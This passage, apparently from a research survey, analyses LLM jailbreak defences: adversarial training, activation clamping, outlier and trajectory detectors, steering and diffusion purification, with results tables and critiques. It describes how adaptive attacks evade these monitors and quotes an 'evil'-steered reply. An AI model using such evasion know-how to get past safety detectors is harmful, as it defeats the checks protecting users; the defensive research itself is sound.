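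The argument depends mostly on the assumption about $\varepsilon$, which Hu and colleagues do not measure. Small errors on each token can add up to a large distance between whole prompts. With 20 independent tokens and a distance of 0.05 on each, the total can reach $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. At a distance of 1 the bound is trivial, because two averages between $-M$ and $M$ can never differ by more than $2M$. The bound applies to prompts sampled from the diffusion model, but the training used only the most effective 1.6% of them. It also concerns an average over natural prompts, so it does not rule out individual prompts that work for an attacker.

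Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful behaviours from a different collection. The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Scrambled" prompts are plain requests with random changes to their characters and word order, and "sampled" prompts come from a diffusion model. An attack with many attempts counts as successful if any attempt works. The last two columns show the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered and its accuracy on MMLU.

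| | Suffixes | Fluent, refined by another model | Scrambled | Sampled | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66 | 64 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 | 64 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44 | 62 |
| CAT with optimised suffixes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 46 | 61 |
| Sampled prompts without perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 54 | 64 |
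| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46 | 64 |
| **Qwen 2.5 14B** | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 75 | 79 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54 | 79 |
| CAT with optimised suffixes | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 39 | 78 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46 | 77 |

On Llama 3, CAT and LAT stopped nearly all the optimised suffixes and every scrambled prompt, but hardly reduced the success of sampled prompts. Training on sampled prompts without perturbations had nearly the opposite effect. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. DAT, which combines the two kinds of training, was the only method that did well against both kinds of attack.

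### What the gains from natural prompts show

The results fit a mixed picture, in which gibberish attacks exploit regions that perturbations can cover and natural prompts exploit gaps in what the model learned to refuse. But the separation is incomplete, because training on sampled prompts alone also cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 39% to 20%, and CAT alone cut the success rate of the fluent prompts by more than half.

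The 88% success rate for sampled prompts also exaggerates how often a single prompt works, because the attack uses 1,024 of them. If the model sees that many independent attempts for every request, a 0.2% chance of success per attempt is enough to produce a rate of 87%. DAT's 32% would correspond to about 0.04% per attempt. This is still a large improvement, but by these estimates the models refused nearly all the sampled prompts even before DAT.

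Part of DAT's advantage may come from generating the training and test prompts with the same method. The requests differed, but the model could have learned to recognise the style of a diffusion model's prompts. The fluent prompts refined by another language model are a more independent test. Against these, DAT improved on CAT by 14 percentage points on Qwen but by only 5 on Llama 3, which is five requests out of 100. CAT with optimised suffixes did better than DAT on Llama 3 and almost as well on Qwen, without any sampled prompts. The main comparison also leaves out past-tense and translated requests, which Hu and colleagues use as examples to introduce the problem.

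In two further experiments by Hu and colleagues, robustness depended on both the number and the effectiveness of the training prompts. Increasing the number of sampled prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of sampled prompts on Llama 3 from 54% to 22%. After adjusting for how often the models answered harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts gave 78% robustness, while training on the 16 least effective gave 39%. Even a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%.

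Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must come from the region where natural attacks are likely. But their comparison varied how well the prompts worked, not how natural they were. Training on a prompt that the model already refuses changes the model little, whether or not the prompt reads like ordinary text. A cleaner test would train one model on natural prompts and another on the same number of equally effective gibberish prompts, then evaluate both on readable jailbreaks from an unrelated source.

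The effect on harmless requests is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of either picture. If natural jailbreaks share a region with harmless requests, learning to refuse them should cause the most unnecessary refusals. On Llama 3, training on sampled prompts alone reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 66% to 54%, but CAT reduced it to 46%. CAT's perturbations can be any length, so they may move harmful requests into regions that harmless ones occupy and teach the model to refuse there too.

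Only measurements of activations could confirm this, and Hu and colleagues report none. DAT's gains are good evidence that earlier training left out many natural prompts, but they don't show whether the activations those prompts produce lie on or off the data manifold.

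## Constraining activations to a normal region

A developer can also defend a model without changing its weights, by pulling unusual activations back into a normal range while the model runs or by blocking the prompts that produce them. These defences, called activation constraints, depend more heavily than adversarial training does on the assumption that jailbreaks push activations off the manifold, because there is nothing to correct if a jailbreak's activations are already normal.

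The choice of normal region also matters. Some developers fit the region to activations from ordinary requests, and others to activations from harmful requests that the model already refuses.

### Activation Boundary Defense

Gao and colleagues concluded from their survey of prompts that jailbreaks work by pushing activations past a safety boundary. Their defence, Activation Boundary Defense, is meant to keep activations inside it. At certain layers, it replaces a coordinate $x$ of the activation with

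$$x' = \alpha \tanh\big(\beta (x - \mu)\big) + \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean value of the coordinates at that layer. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so $x'$ is never more than $\alpha$ away from $\mu$. With $\mu = 0$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1/3$, a coordinate of 0.5 becomes 0.495, and a coordinate of 6 becomes 2.89. The ordinary value hardly changes, while the extreme one loses more than half its size.

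The formula preserves the ordinary value in this example only because $\alpha\beta = 1$. Close to the mean, it multiplies every deviation by $\alpha\beta$. Gao and colleagues started their search for good settings from $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so $\alpha\beta = 0.5$. At those settings, 0.5 becomes 0.245 and 6 becomes 0.995, and every coordinate the formula touches loses at least half its distance from the mean. This contracts the activation toward one point, shrinking ordinary values as well as outliers. The search then adjusted the settings, but the paper does not list the final values, so it is unclear how much the tested defence changed ordinary coordinates.

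The search also chose which layers to defend. It gave a weight of 0.8 to the refusal rate under a suffix attack and 0.2 to the share of layers left undefended. It selected mostly early and middle layers, including layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna 7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama 2 7B. Gao and colleagues see this as support for their view that jailbreaks act mainly in those layers. But the search started with the defence on at layers 2 and 12, so its selection of the same layers in Llama 2 is weak evidence.

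The mean $\mu$ comes from 400 harmful requests, so the defence pulls activations toward those of plain harmful requests. It doesn't first check whether a prompt is suspicious, so it alters the activations of harmless prompts too. This seems to have done little damage. A judge model rated Vicuna's answers to 1,000 ordinary instructions at 3.33 out of 5 with the defence and 3.28 without it, and the time per query rose by 0.5%. These figures are the basis for the claim that the defence reduces general ability by less than 2%. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test, since a pull toward harmful requests is most likely to cause unnecessary refusals there.

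Gao and colleagues report an average defence rate above 98%. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that each model refused, first without the defence and then with it.

| | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 88%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Suffixes optimised for each request | 4%, 100% | 50%, 100% |
| Readable prompts from automated search | 6%, 44% | 98%, 100% |
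| Fluent prompts refined by another language model | 30%, 76% | 72%, 92% |
| Requests set inside layered fictional scenes | 10%, 58% | 74%, 100% |

Averaged over the four attacks, the rate is 98% for Llama 2 and about 70% for Vicuna. Llama 2 also refused most of the readable jailbreaks without any defense. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to Vicuna's weaker safety training, which leaves it with a less distinct boundary.

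On Vicuna, the defence again worked far better against optimised suffixes than against readable prompts, as one would expect if suffixes push activations out of the normal range and readable prompts mostly don't. Part of the gap may come from the tuning, which used a suffix attack but no readable-prompt attacks. Gao and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it, and they expect it to lead to new attacks.

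### Why limits on single coordinates do not enclose a manifold

The formula treats an activation as normal if each coordinate is in its usual range. But a manifold depends on how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.99. Natural activations then lie close to the diagonal line on which the two are equal. The point $(1, -1)$ is only one standard deviation from the mean in each coordinate, but its Mahalanobis distance is

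$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1 - 0.99}} \approx 14.1.$$

The point $(1, 1)$ is just as far from the mean in each coordinate, but its distance is about 1. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1/3$, the formula moves $(1, -1)$ to about $(0.96, -0.96)$, where the distance is still 13.6. Limits on single coordinates confine points to a box, but the data fill only a thin diagonal strip of it.

Limits on individual coordinates can also miss a jailbreak when the coordinates are uncorrelated, if the jailbreak spreads its effect over many of them. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates with standard deviation 1, and a jailbreak moves it by 30 in a random direction. A typical coordinate changes by only about $30/64 \approx 0.47$, so almost none of them looks unusual. But the activation's distance from the mean rises from about 64 to about 70.7, which is more than nine times that distance's standard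 deviation of 0.7. A limit of three standard deviations per coordinate would also alter almost every normal prompt's activations, because about 11 of the 4,096 coordinates in an ordinary activation exceed it.

A region with slanted sides can fit a diagonal strip better than a box can. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* tests one such method, SaP, which Chen, As and Krause published in 2025. It counts the activation $z$ at one layer as safe if

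$$\phi_j^\top z \le \xi_j \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, J.$$

Each inequality puts $z$ on one side of a flat face, and together the faces bound a region called a polytope. With 50 faces in 4,096 dimensions, at least 4,046 independent directions run parallel to every face, so an activation can move any distance along them without crossing one. On Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, SaP detected none of the suffixes that attackers optimised with full knowledge of it. The paper attributes this to the freedom of movement that the faces leave.

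### Detection by outlier score

An outlier detector leaves the activation where it is, measures how far it is from normal, and blocks the prompt if the distance exceeds a threshold. Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account, but in thousands of dimensions even a large departure can disappear among the natural variation. Representation Trajectory Verification, from *Revisiting JBShield*, avoids this by reducing each prompt to 15 numbers. On Llama 3 8B, it works as follows:

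1. Compute a refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32.
2. At each of these layers, take the activations of the prompt's last five tokens and measure their cosine similarity with that layer's refusal direction. The 15 results form the prompt's fingerprint.
3. Fit one mean and covariance to the fingerprints of 100 harmless prompts, and another to those of 100 harmful prompts.
4. Score a new prompt $x$ by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer group,

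$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\, d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big).$$

5. Flag the prompt if its score is above the 95th percentile for the two groups.

A plain harmful request counts as normal under this rule, because the model reliably refuses it. The detector needs no examples of jailbreaks.

The researchers first tested the detector on suffixes they had designed to defeat JBShield, an earlier detector. The median score was 7.1 for these suffixes and 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts. The new detector caught all 164 suffixes while flagging about 5% of normal prompts. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it caught 81% of the suffixes. At layer 18, harmless and harmful prompts had similarities of opposite sign, and the suffixes had similarities near zero. By layer 32, the suffixes had moved toward the harmful prompts. The researchers conclude that the suffixes occupy a region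 separate from both harmless and harmful prompts.

This is good evidence of an unusual combination of values, but it has limits. The region lies in the space of fingerprints, and a prompt can have an unusual fingerprint without being far from natural text in the full activation space. The comparison groups contained only plain requests. The researchers had also optimised the suffixes to reduce alignment with the refusal direction, mostly at layer 18 or layer 32, so a value near zero at layer 18 is partly what they were optimising for.

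In tests on other jailbreaks, with 50 prompts of each kind, the detector caught 88% of ordinary optimised suffixes, 72% of readable prompts from automated search, 58% of fluent prompts refined by another language model, and every request written in Zulu or in a text encoding. The Zulu and encoding results may have little to do with jailbreaking, since the detector had been given no harmless text in those forms and might flag that too. The paper reports no test on harmless Zulu prompts.

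The researchers then attacked their own detector, using full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the suffixes aimed at JBShield. Up to 53% of those suffixes had succeeded, whereas JBShield's developers had reported a 0% success rate for adaptive attacks, so the strength of an adaptive attack matters as much as whether one is tried.

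The researchers attribute the 7% to a conflict between suppressing refusal and matching the fingerprint of a harmless prompt. The conflict does not seem fundamental, because the model routinely answers harmless requests, which have harmless fingerprints by definition. The low figure may reflect the limits of this search, which had 600 steps per request and could only add a suffix. Fluent prompts written without knowledge of the detector already evaded it 42% of the time.

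Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can behave harmfully while detectors, including ones based on Mahalanobis distance, score their activations as normal. A normal score therefore does not guarantee that a prompt is safe. It also does not guarantee that the prompt's activation is typical, as Finlayson and colleagues showed using artificial activations.

### Following activations across layers

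A detector that looks at one layer can miss a departure at another. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* describes a method that uses every layer. It compares a new prompt with a bank of 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, it ranks the bank by distance from the new prompt's activation and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts. The average is 5.5 if those ten are the closest prompts in the bank, and 25.5 if the 20 closest prompts are harmful and the next ten are benign. The method then checks whether the list of averages, one per layer, looks like the lists from benign prompts.

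Using ranks instead of distances avoids having to decide how large a distance is abnormal. A quarter of the benign bank is harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods. On Llama 2 7B, the method wrongly flagged only 2% of new prompts like these. Its average score across ten types of jailbreak was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

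Attackers who knew the method could not use its gradient, because ranks change in jumps, so they optimised against an approximation. The detector still caught 76% of their attempts on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. Four other detectors, including SaP, caught between 0% and 28% on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. A better approximation might evade the detector more often, and the paper acknowledges that a future attack could keep its activations near those of benign prompts at every layer.

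On Llama 2, 72% of the attempts jailbroke the model and 24% escaped detection. The paper multiplies these rates to estimate that 17% did both, which assumes that success and escape are independent. The true figure could be as low as 0% if the attempts that look most normal are also the ones that fail, or as high as 24% if every attempt that escaped detection succeeded.

False alarms limit all such detectors in practice. On optimised suffixes, this method caught 93% of jailbreaks when it was allowed to flag 5% of benign prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, only about 2% of the prompts it flagged would be jailbreaks. Allowing it to flag only 0.1% of benign prompts would raise that share to about 16%, but the method would then catch only 19% of jailbreaks.

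### Following activations during the reply

Both of these detectors stop at the end of the prompt. *TrajGuard* follows the activations as the model writes its reply. Its developers fitted a benign region and a harmful region to the activations of 8,000 benign and 10,000 harmful instructions. At each new token, the method computes a risk score at eight layers,

$$r_t = d_{\text{benign}}(h_t) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h_t),$$

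and averages it over layers and recent tokens. If the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the model pauses, and a judge, by default the same model, decides whether the text so far is unsafe.

At the end of the prompt, the activations of jailbreaks often overlapped with those of benign prompts. They then drifted toward the harmful region during the reply, almost at once in Vicuna 7B and after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B. The initial overlap fits an on-manifold account of the prompt, at least within the subspace where the method measures distance. The later drift is less surprising, because a reply with harmful instructions is itself harmful text, and one would expect its activations to resemble those of other harmful text however the prompt obtained it.

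TrajGuard reduced the average success rate of 12 jailbreaks on four models from 52–75% without a defence to 2–10%. Its accuracy depends heavily on the judge. Without the judge, the false alarm rate on benign prompts was 18.4 percentage points higher than the undefended model's, compared with 1.0 point higher for the full method. The system uses activations mainly to decide when to call the judge, which makes it about four times faster than calling the judge every 40 tokens. It stepped in after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but took about 86 for requests set in layered fictional scenes, by which time a reply may already contain something useful to the attacker.

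The risk score is a difference between two distances, so it does not measure whether an activation is normal. An activation at distance 40 from the benign region and 41 from the harmful region scores −1 and raises no alarm, although it is far from both. Representation Trajectory Verification would give the same pair of distances a score of 40. TrajGuard does not test an attacker with full access to the model and the defence, and calls this an open challenge.

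### Restoring refusal while sparing harmless prompts

Adding the refusal direction to every activation stops nearly all jailbreaks, but the model then refuses harmless requests as well. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, make the push depend on the activation:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h, \qquad \Delta = \tilde{\Delta} P.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength, and $P$ is a projection that removes the directions in which benign activations mainly lie. $P$ therefore maps benign activations close to zero, which makes $\Delta h$ close to zero for them too. The method then fits $\tilde{\Delta}$ by least squares so that the activation of a harmful prompt produces the refusal direction $r$.

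Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that benign activations always have a second coordinate of zero, while harmful requests have a second coordinate of 2. The projection $P$ keeps only the second coordinate, and $\tilde{\Delta}$ turns a value of 2 into a push of $r$. A recipe request at $(5, 0)$ gets no push, a jailbreak at $(5, 2)$ gets the full push, and a jailbreak at $(5, 1)$ gets half. A jailbreak at $(5, 0)$ also gets no push, because its activation is identical to the recipe request's. In a real model, benign activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest values as zero.

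The table gives the share of jailbreaks each model resisted, averaged over seven kinds, followed by a utility score out of 100. This score averages results on harmless questions that sound dangerous, general instructions and two sets of mathematics problems.

| | No defence | Refusal direction added to every prompt | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48%, 67 | 100%, 29 | 92%, 67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21%, 78 | 100%, 20 | 97%, 76 |
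| Gemma 2 9B | 25%, 64 | 99%, 2 | 98%, 62 |

The comparison with CAST shows how a poorly chosen normal region can fail. CAST steers only when an activation is similar enough to those of harmful prompts. With CAST, none of the three models solved any of the mathematics problems, and Sheng and colleagues think this is because CAST mistook the problems for malicious prompts.

AlphaSteer's results are also indirect evidence about where jailbreaks lie. It can act only on the part of an activation outside the main benign directions, so most of these jailbreaks must have had such a part. That includes fluent prompts refined by another language model, which the three models resisted 88% to 98% of the time. But the method relies on plain harmful requests also having a part outside those directions, and those requests are ordinary text. AlphaSteer may therefore be picking up a remaining signal of harm,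 of the kind that *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found in some jailbreaks, rather than a departure from natural language. The weakest result, 63% for Llama 3.1 on requests written in cipher, is consistent with this, because a cipher may keep the model from representing the harm at the layers where the method acts. The main experiments used existing jailbreaks, not attacks adapted to the defence.

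### Building the constraint into training

A developer can also train a model to keep its own activations in the desired region, so that nothing has to correct them later. Irpan and colleagues introduced Activation Consistency Training for this purpose in 2025. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied it to five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They paired each plain harmful request $p$ with a jailbreak $\tilde{p}$ of the same request and minimised

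$$\sum_{\ell} \sum_{t} \big\lVert h_\theta(\tilde{p})_{\ell,t} - h_{\theta_0}(p)_{\ell,t} \big\rVert^2,$$

where $h_{\theta_0}$ is the activation in the original model and $h_\theta$ the activation in the model being trained. The sum covers every layer $\ell$ and the last tokens $t$ that both prompts share, usually about six fixed tokens that mark the start of the reply. A second term does the same for ordinary prompts, pairing each with itself, so that their activations stay where they were.

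Unlike latent adversarial training, this method trains the model to produce the same activations for a jailbreak as for the plain request, which it already refuses. This doesn't require defining a normal region or knowing whether the jailbreak left it. But the method needs example jailbreaks, and it can only be expected to work on jailbreaks that resemble them in some way.

Training on about 100 pairs per model cut the success rate of existing jailbreaks to 4% or less on four of the five models. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate language model to jailbreak each target. It succeeded on nearly every request to the undefended models but almost never against three of those trained for consistency. Training on the original model's replies, without matching activations, was a less reliable defense. Scores on general knowledge fell by a few points. The attacker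 learned only from the target's replies and their scores, and Shah and colleagues caution that one with access to gradients might do better.

They also replaced each trained model's reasoning with a compliant chain of thought from the undefended model. The model trained on activations still tended to refuse, while the one trained on replies often complied. This suggests the refusal is largely settled before the reasoning begins, at the tokens where the training acted.

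The training seems to have moved activations mainly along one direction, which Shah and colleagues estimated by averaging the difference between the trained and original models' activations. On Qwen3 8B, adding a large multiple of this direction made the original model refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it made the trained model comply with most of them. Adding that multiple also made the original model refuse about 21% of benign prompts, but adding half as much caused almost no such refusals. So the defence can resist jailbreak prompts and still fail against someone who can edit activations, as Mishra and colleagues found for latent adversarial training.

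### What each defence should catch

We would expect different results from these methods depending on whether a jailbreak's activations leave the typical region or stay in it. The table has a column for each case.

| Defence | Activations leave the region | Activations stay in the region | Adaptive attack in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Boundary Defense | Works if single coordinates become extreme, but misses unusual combinations | Fails, unless the contraction toward harmful requests is enough to restore refusal | None |
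| Representation Trajectory Verification | Catches departures that change alignment with refusal, but misses others | Misses jailbreaks with a harmless fingerprint | Suffixes, 7% success |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | Catches departures that change the ranking of neighbours | Catches jailbreaks that start near harmful prompts, but misses those near benign prompts throughout | Suffixes, 76% and 85% detected |
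| TrajGuard | Works once the reply resembles harmful text | Works once the reply resembles harmful text | None |
| AlphaSteer | Works if the departure resembles that of harmful requests | Fails if the activation lies within the main benign directions | None in the main experiments |
| Activation Consistency Training | Works on jailbreaks similar to the training examples | Works on jailbreaks similar to the training examples | Trained attacker without gradients, near zero success on three of five models |

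Neither picture alone easily explains the results for fluent prompts refined by another language model. Representation Trajectory Verification missed 42% of them on Llama 3 8B, as the on-manifold picture would predict, but AlphaSteer stopped 98% of such prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but these jailbreaks may look harmless in 15 measurements of refusal and still leave some information about the harmful request elsewhere in the activation.

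The adaptive tests of these defences also leave out an attacker who writes fluent prompts and can check that the activations look normal. This attacker would be the most dangerous if jailbreaks can stay on the manifold. The attackers with full access to the model and the detector searched only for suffixes, and the attacker that wrote whole prompts could not see activations.

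## Projecting inputs or activations back onto the manifold

A developer can also replace an unusual input or activation with a nearby one that a model of natural data finds likely. This is manifold projection, and researchers have tested it on images against adaptive attacks since 2018. For a point $x$ on the manifold and a small displacement, an ideal projection $P$ gives

$$P(x + \delta_{\text{tangent}} + \delta_{\text{normal}}) \approx x + \delta_{\text{tangent}}.$$

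Projection removes the part of an attack's displacement that is normal to the manifold and keeps the tangent part, so it can only undo attacks that depend on leaving the manifold.

The linear classifier with 98 unused coordinates shows how much projection can help. The shortest attack on it had length 0.198, but its component along the manifold was only 0.039. An ideal projection leaves only that component, and the attack fails because the input must move a distance of 1 along the manifold to cross the boundary. An attacker who knows about the projection must therefore make a change of length 1, about five times as long as before. This is a gain if the attacker may only make small changes, as in most tests on images, but someone writing a jailbreak can change every word.

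Projection can also remove a jailbreak's off-manifold movement without restoring refusal. In the earlier example, two jailbreaks each moved an activation 39.5 toward the centre of harmless requests and 30 sideways, the first within the tangent space and the second within the normal space. Projection doesn't change the first activation, and it removes the sideways movement of the second. But the second activation is still 39.5 closer to the centre of harmless requests than it was before the jailbreak, so the model will refuse again only if the sideways movement had stopped it from refusing.

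### Image purifiers under adaptive attack

Two early defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, used generative models to purify images before classifying them. PixelDefend's model predicts an image pixel by pixel, while Defense-GAN's turns a short code into an image. Gradient-based attacks work poorly against such defences because it is hard to calculate how a change in the input will affect the classifier after purification. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got round this by running the purifier to get the classifier's answer, but treating it as if it returned the image unchanged when calculating the gradient. This works because a purifier is supposed to return an image close to its input. The poor record that Kindermans and Staats describe is based on these attacks.

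In 2022, Nie and colleagues revived the idea with DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. DiffPure adds a moderate amount of random noise to the input, removes the noise in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should drown out a faint adversarial pattern, and the denoising should replace it with detail typical of natural images. In the original test on CIFAR-10, the classifier still classified 70.64% of attacked images correctly.

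That test was flawed. As *ADBM* (2024) explains, computing the gradient through dozens of denoising steps took too much memory, so Nie and colleagues approximated it, and later work showed that the approximation made the attack too weak. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and also found DiffPure less robust than first claimed. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy falling as the attacks improved. The second row comes from *DiffAttack* (2023), and Yuezhang and Wei (2025) collect the others except the last in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*.

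| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Original test, approximate gradients | 70.6% |
| DiffAttack | 46.9% |
| Full gradients, averaged over many random runs | 46.8% |
| Re-evaluation in *ADBM* | 45.8% |
| Attacker knows the random noise in advance | 16.8% |
| Smooth, low-frequency changes | 0.0% |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that an attack that treats the purifier as doing nothing is effective against blurring and JPEG compression, which leave clean images nearly unchanged, but much less effective against diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. So a diffusion purifier that survives this attack may still be weak.

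Much of the apparent robustness comes from the random noise used in purification. Yuezhang and Wei found that redrawing this noise caused about 170 times as much variance in a purified image as small changes to the input did. An attacker who averages the gradient over many draws gets a direction that isn't especially effective for any one of them. Its correlation with the best direction for the draw the defence used was 0.17. Against Yuezhang and Wei's own diffusion purifier, an attack without averaging left accuracy at 71.9%, averaging lowered it to 59.3%, and using the same noise for the attack and the test lowered it to 23.7%.

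The last figure measures how much the purifier itself protects. A real attacker usually cannot know the noise in advance, so a single attempt would succeed less often. But the defence draws new noise each time, which helps an attacker who can try again. If an altered image fools the classifier on 30% of draws, submitting it ten times gives a 97% chance of at least one success.

Testing these defences properly takes a lot of compute. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on just 64 images took two days on two A100 processors and lowered the estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. Some of those errors may be due to the purifier's randomness, which can make the classifier misclassify images it previously got right.

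### What diffusion purifiers remove

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved adversarial CIFAR-10 images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also finds that purifiers usually smooth or redirect an adversarial change and rarely reverse it.

Purifiers compress clouds of altered images. With the noise held fixed, one cloud shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24 around a new centre. If the image at that centre is still recognisable, the classifier gives the right answer for most of the cloud. Stronger noise compresses more. When the purifier added 10 steps of noise, it kept 55% of the length of a small random change, and accuracy under attack was 0.1%. With 150 steps, it kept 20%, and accuracy was 35%. But too much noise also makes the image unrecognisable.

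Yuezhang and Wei use a Gaussian model to explain which changes survive. If the purifier repeatedly takes a small step of size $h$ towards more probable images, each step multiplies a displacement along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose natural data have a standard deviation of 5 along the manifold and 0.5 off it, and $h$ is 0.05. Each step keeps 99.8% of a displacement along the manifold and 80% of one off it. After 20 steps, 96% of the displacement along the manifold remains, but only about 1% of the displacement off it. Real diffusion models also shrink off-manifold changes most, but as they remove noise they turn part of what is left into movement along the manifold, so projection separates the two parts less cleanly than the formula for $P$ suggests.

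An attacker can exploit this by making changes that the purifier will keep. In 2025 Kassis, Hengartner and Yu introduced DiffBreak, which spreads smooth, low-frequency changes across the image. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, explain that these changes stay closer to the statistics of natural images, so standard denoisers struggle to remove them. In their test, a version of DiffPure got every attacked image wrong. This would be expected if purifiers mainly remove off-manifold changes. But DiffBreak limits how different the image looks, whereas the usual tests cap the change to each pixel, so the attack may also have succeeded because its changes were larger.

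Wesego and Rooshenas propose a purifier that adjusts the image repeatedly instead of adding and removing noise once. At each step it denoises the image at several noise levels, starts from the coarsest result, which has lost most of the attack, and adds detail from the finer ones. Under DiffBreak, on 64 images, a version of this purifier kept 90% accuracy and an earlier purifier of the same general kind kept 85%. Both also included a component trained on examples of adversarial changes, so they used information about attacks as well as natural images. Under a different attack, on 128 images, accuracy was 88% with this component and 71% without it.

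Researchers have since started testing purifiers on pages that AI agents process as images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) sets out a protocol that scores each defence on the most damaging of several attacks on each page, including attacks that survive compression and rescaling. The protocol also includes an adaptive attack that optimises the image through the defence. Researchers have rarely tested activation defences this rigorously.

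### A diffusion model of activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, built a similar projection for language models, called the Generative Latent Prior. They ran web text through Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, collected one billion activations from the middle layer, and trained diffusion models on them. During training, they mixed each activation $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

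$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

and the network learned to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. Starting from pure noise and taking small steps the other way produces a new, artificial activation.

To project an existing activation, they start partway along this path:

1. Rescale the activation so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 across natural text.
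2. Mix it with an equal amount of noise, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$.
3. Remove the noise over about 20 small steps.
4. Undo the rescaling.

If activations were Gaussian, we could calculate exactly how much of a displacement survives. Along a direction in which the rescaled activations have standard deviation $\sigma$, an ideal version of this procedure keeps a share

$$\frac{(1-t)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2\sigma^2 + t^2}}.$$

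At $t = 0.5$, 95% of the movement survives when $\sigma$ is 3, and 10% survives when $\sigma$ is 0.1. The projection therefore keeps most movement in directions where natural text varies a lot and removes most movement in the others. Adding more noise removes more movement, but it also removes ordinary content. At $t = 0.9$, only 32% survives even when $\sigma$ is 3.

The accuracy of any such projection is limited by how well it models natural activations. Luo and colleagues evaluated their model with two measures and compared it with sparse autoencoders. The first measure, Fréchet distance, is how much a set of artificial activations differs from a set of real ones. The second is how much worse the language model predicts text when reconstructed activations replace the originals.

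| | Sparse autoencoder | Generative Latent Prior | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, Llama 1B | 1.99 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Fréchet distance, Llama 8B | 6.91 | 5.93 | 2.60 |
| Increase in prediction loss, Llama 8B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Increase in prediction loss, Llama 8B Instruct | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0 |

The best possible Fréchet distance is above zero because even two samples of real activations differ. On the larger model, the prior closed less than a quarter of the gap between the autoencoder's distance and this limit.

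The Fréchet distance also uses only the mean and covariance of each set, so the artificial activations that Finlayson and colleagues drew from a Gaussian would get a nearly perfect score, even though the model's layers process them quite differently from natural ones. The prediction loss is stronger evidence because it depends on how the rest of the model processes the activations. The last row is encouraging for practical use because the diffusion model learned only from the base model and still worked fairly well on the version trained to follow instructions.

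### Harmful behaviour can survive projection

Luo and colleagues designed the projection to improve steering. Adding a large vector to an activation can produce the intended behaviour but ruin the model's fluency, and they suspected this happens because the activation leaves the manifold. They steered models towards positive sentiment, towards 500 randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder, and towards three personality traits, then projected the steered activations. Another language model judged how strongly each reply showed the intended trait and how fluent it was. Projection allowed a stronger steering effect at the same level of fluency.

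One of the traits was an "evil" persona. Luo and colleagues compared replies at a fluency score of 34 out of 100, which took a steering strength of 2.0 without projection and 3.0 with it. Projection therefore let them steer harder towards the persona for the same loss of fluency. When asked what society should do with criminals, the steered model gave a muddled summary of opinions without projection, but called for punishment through fear and agony with it.

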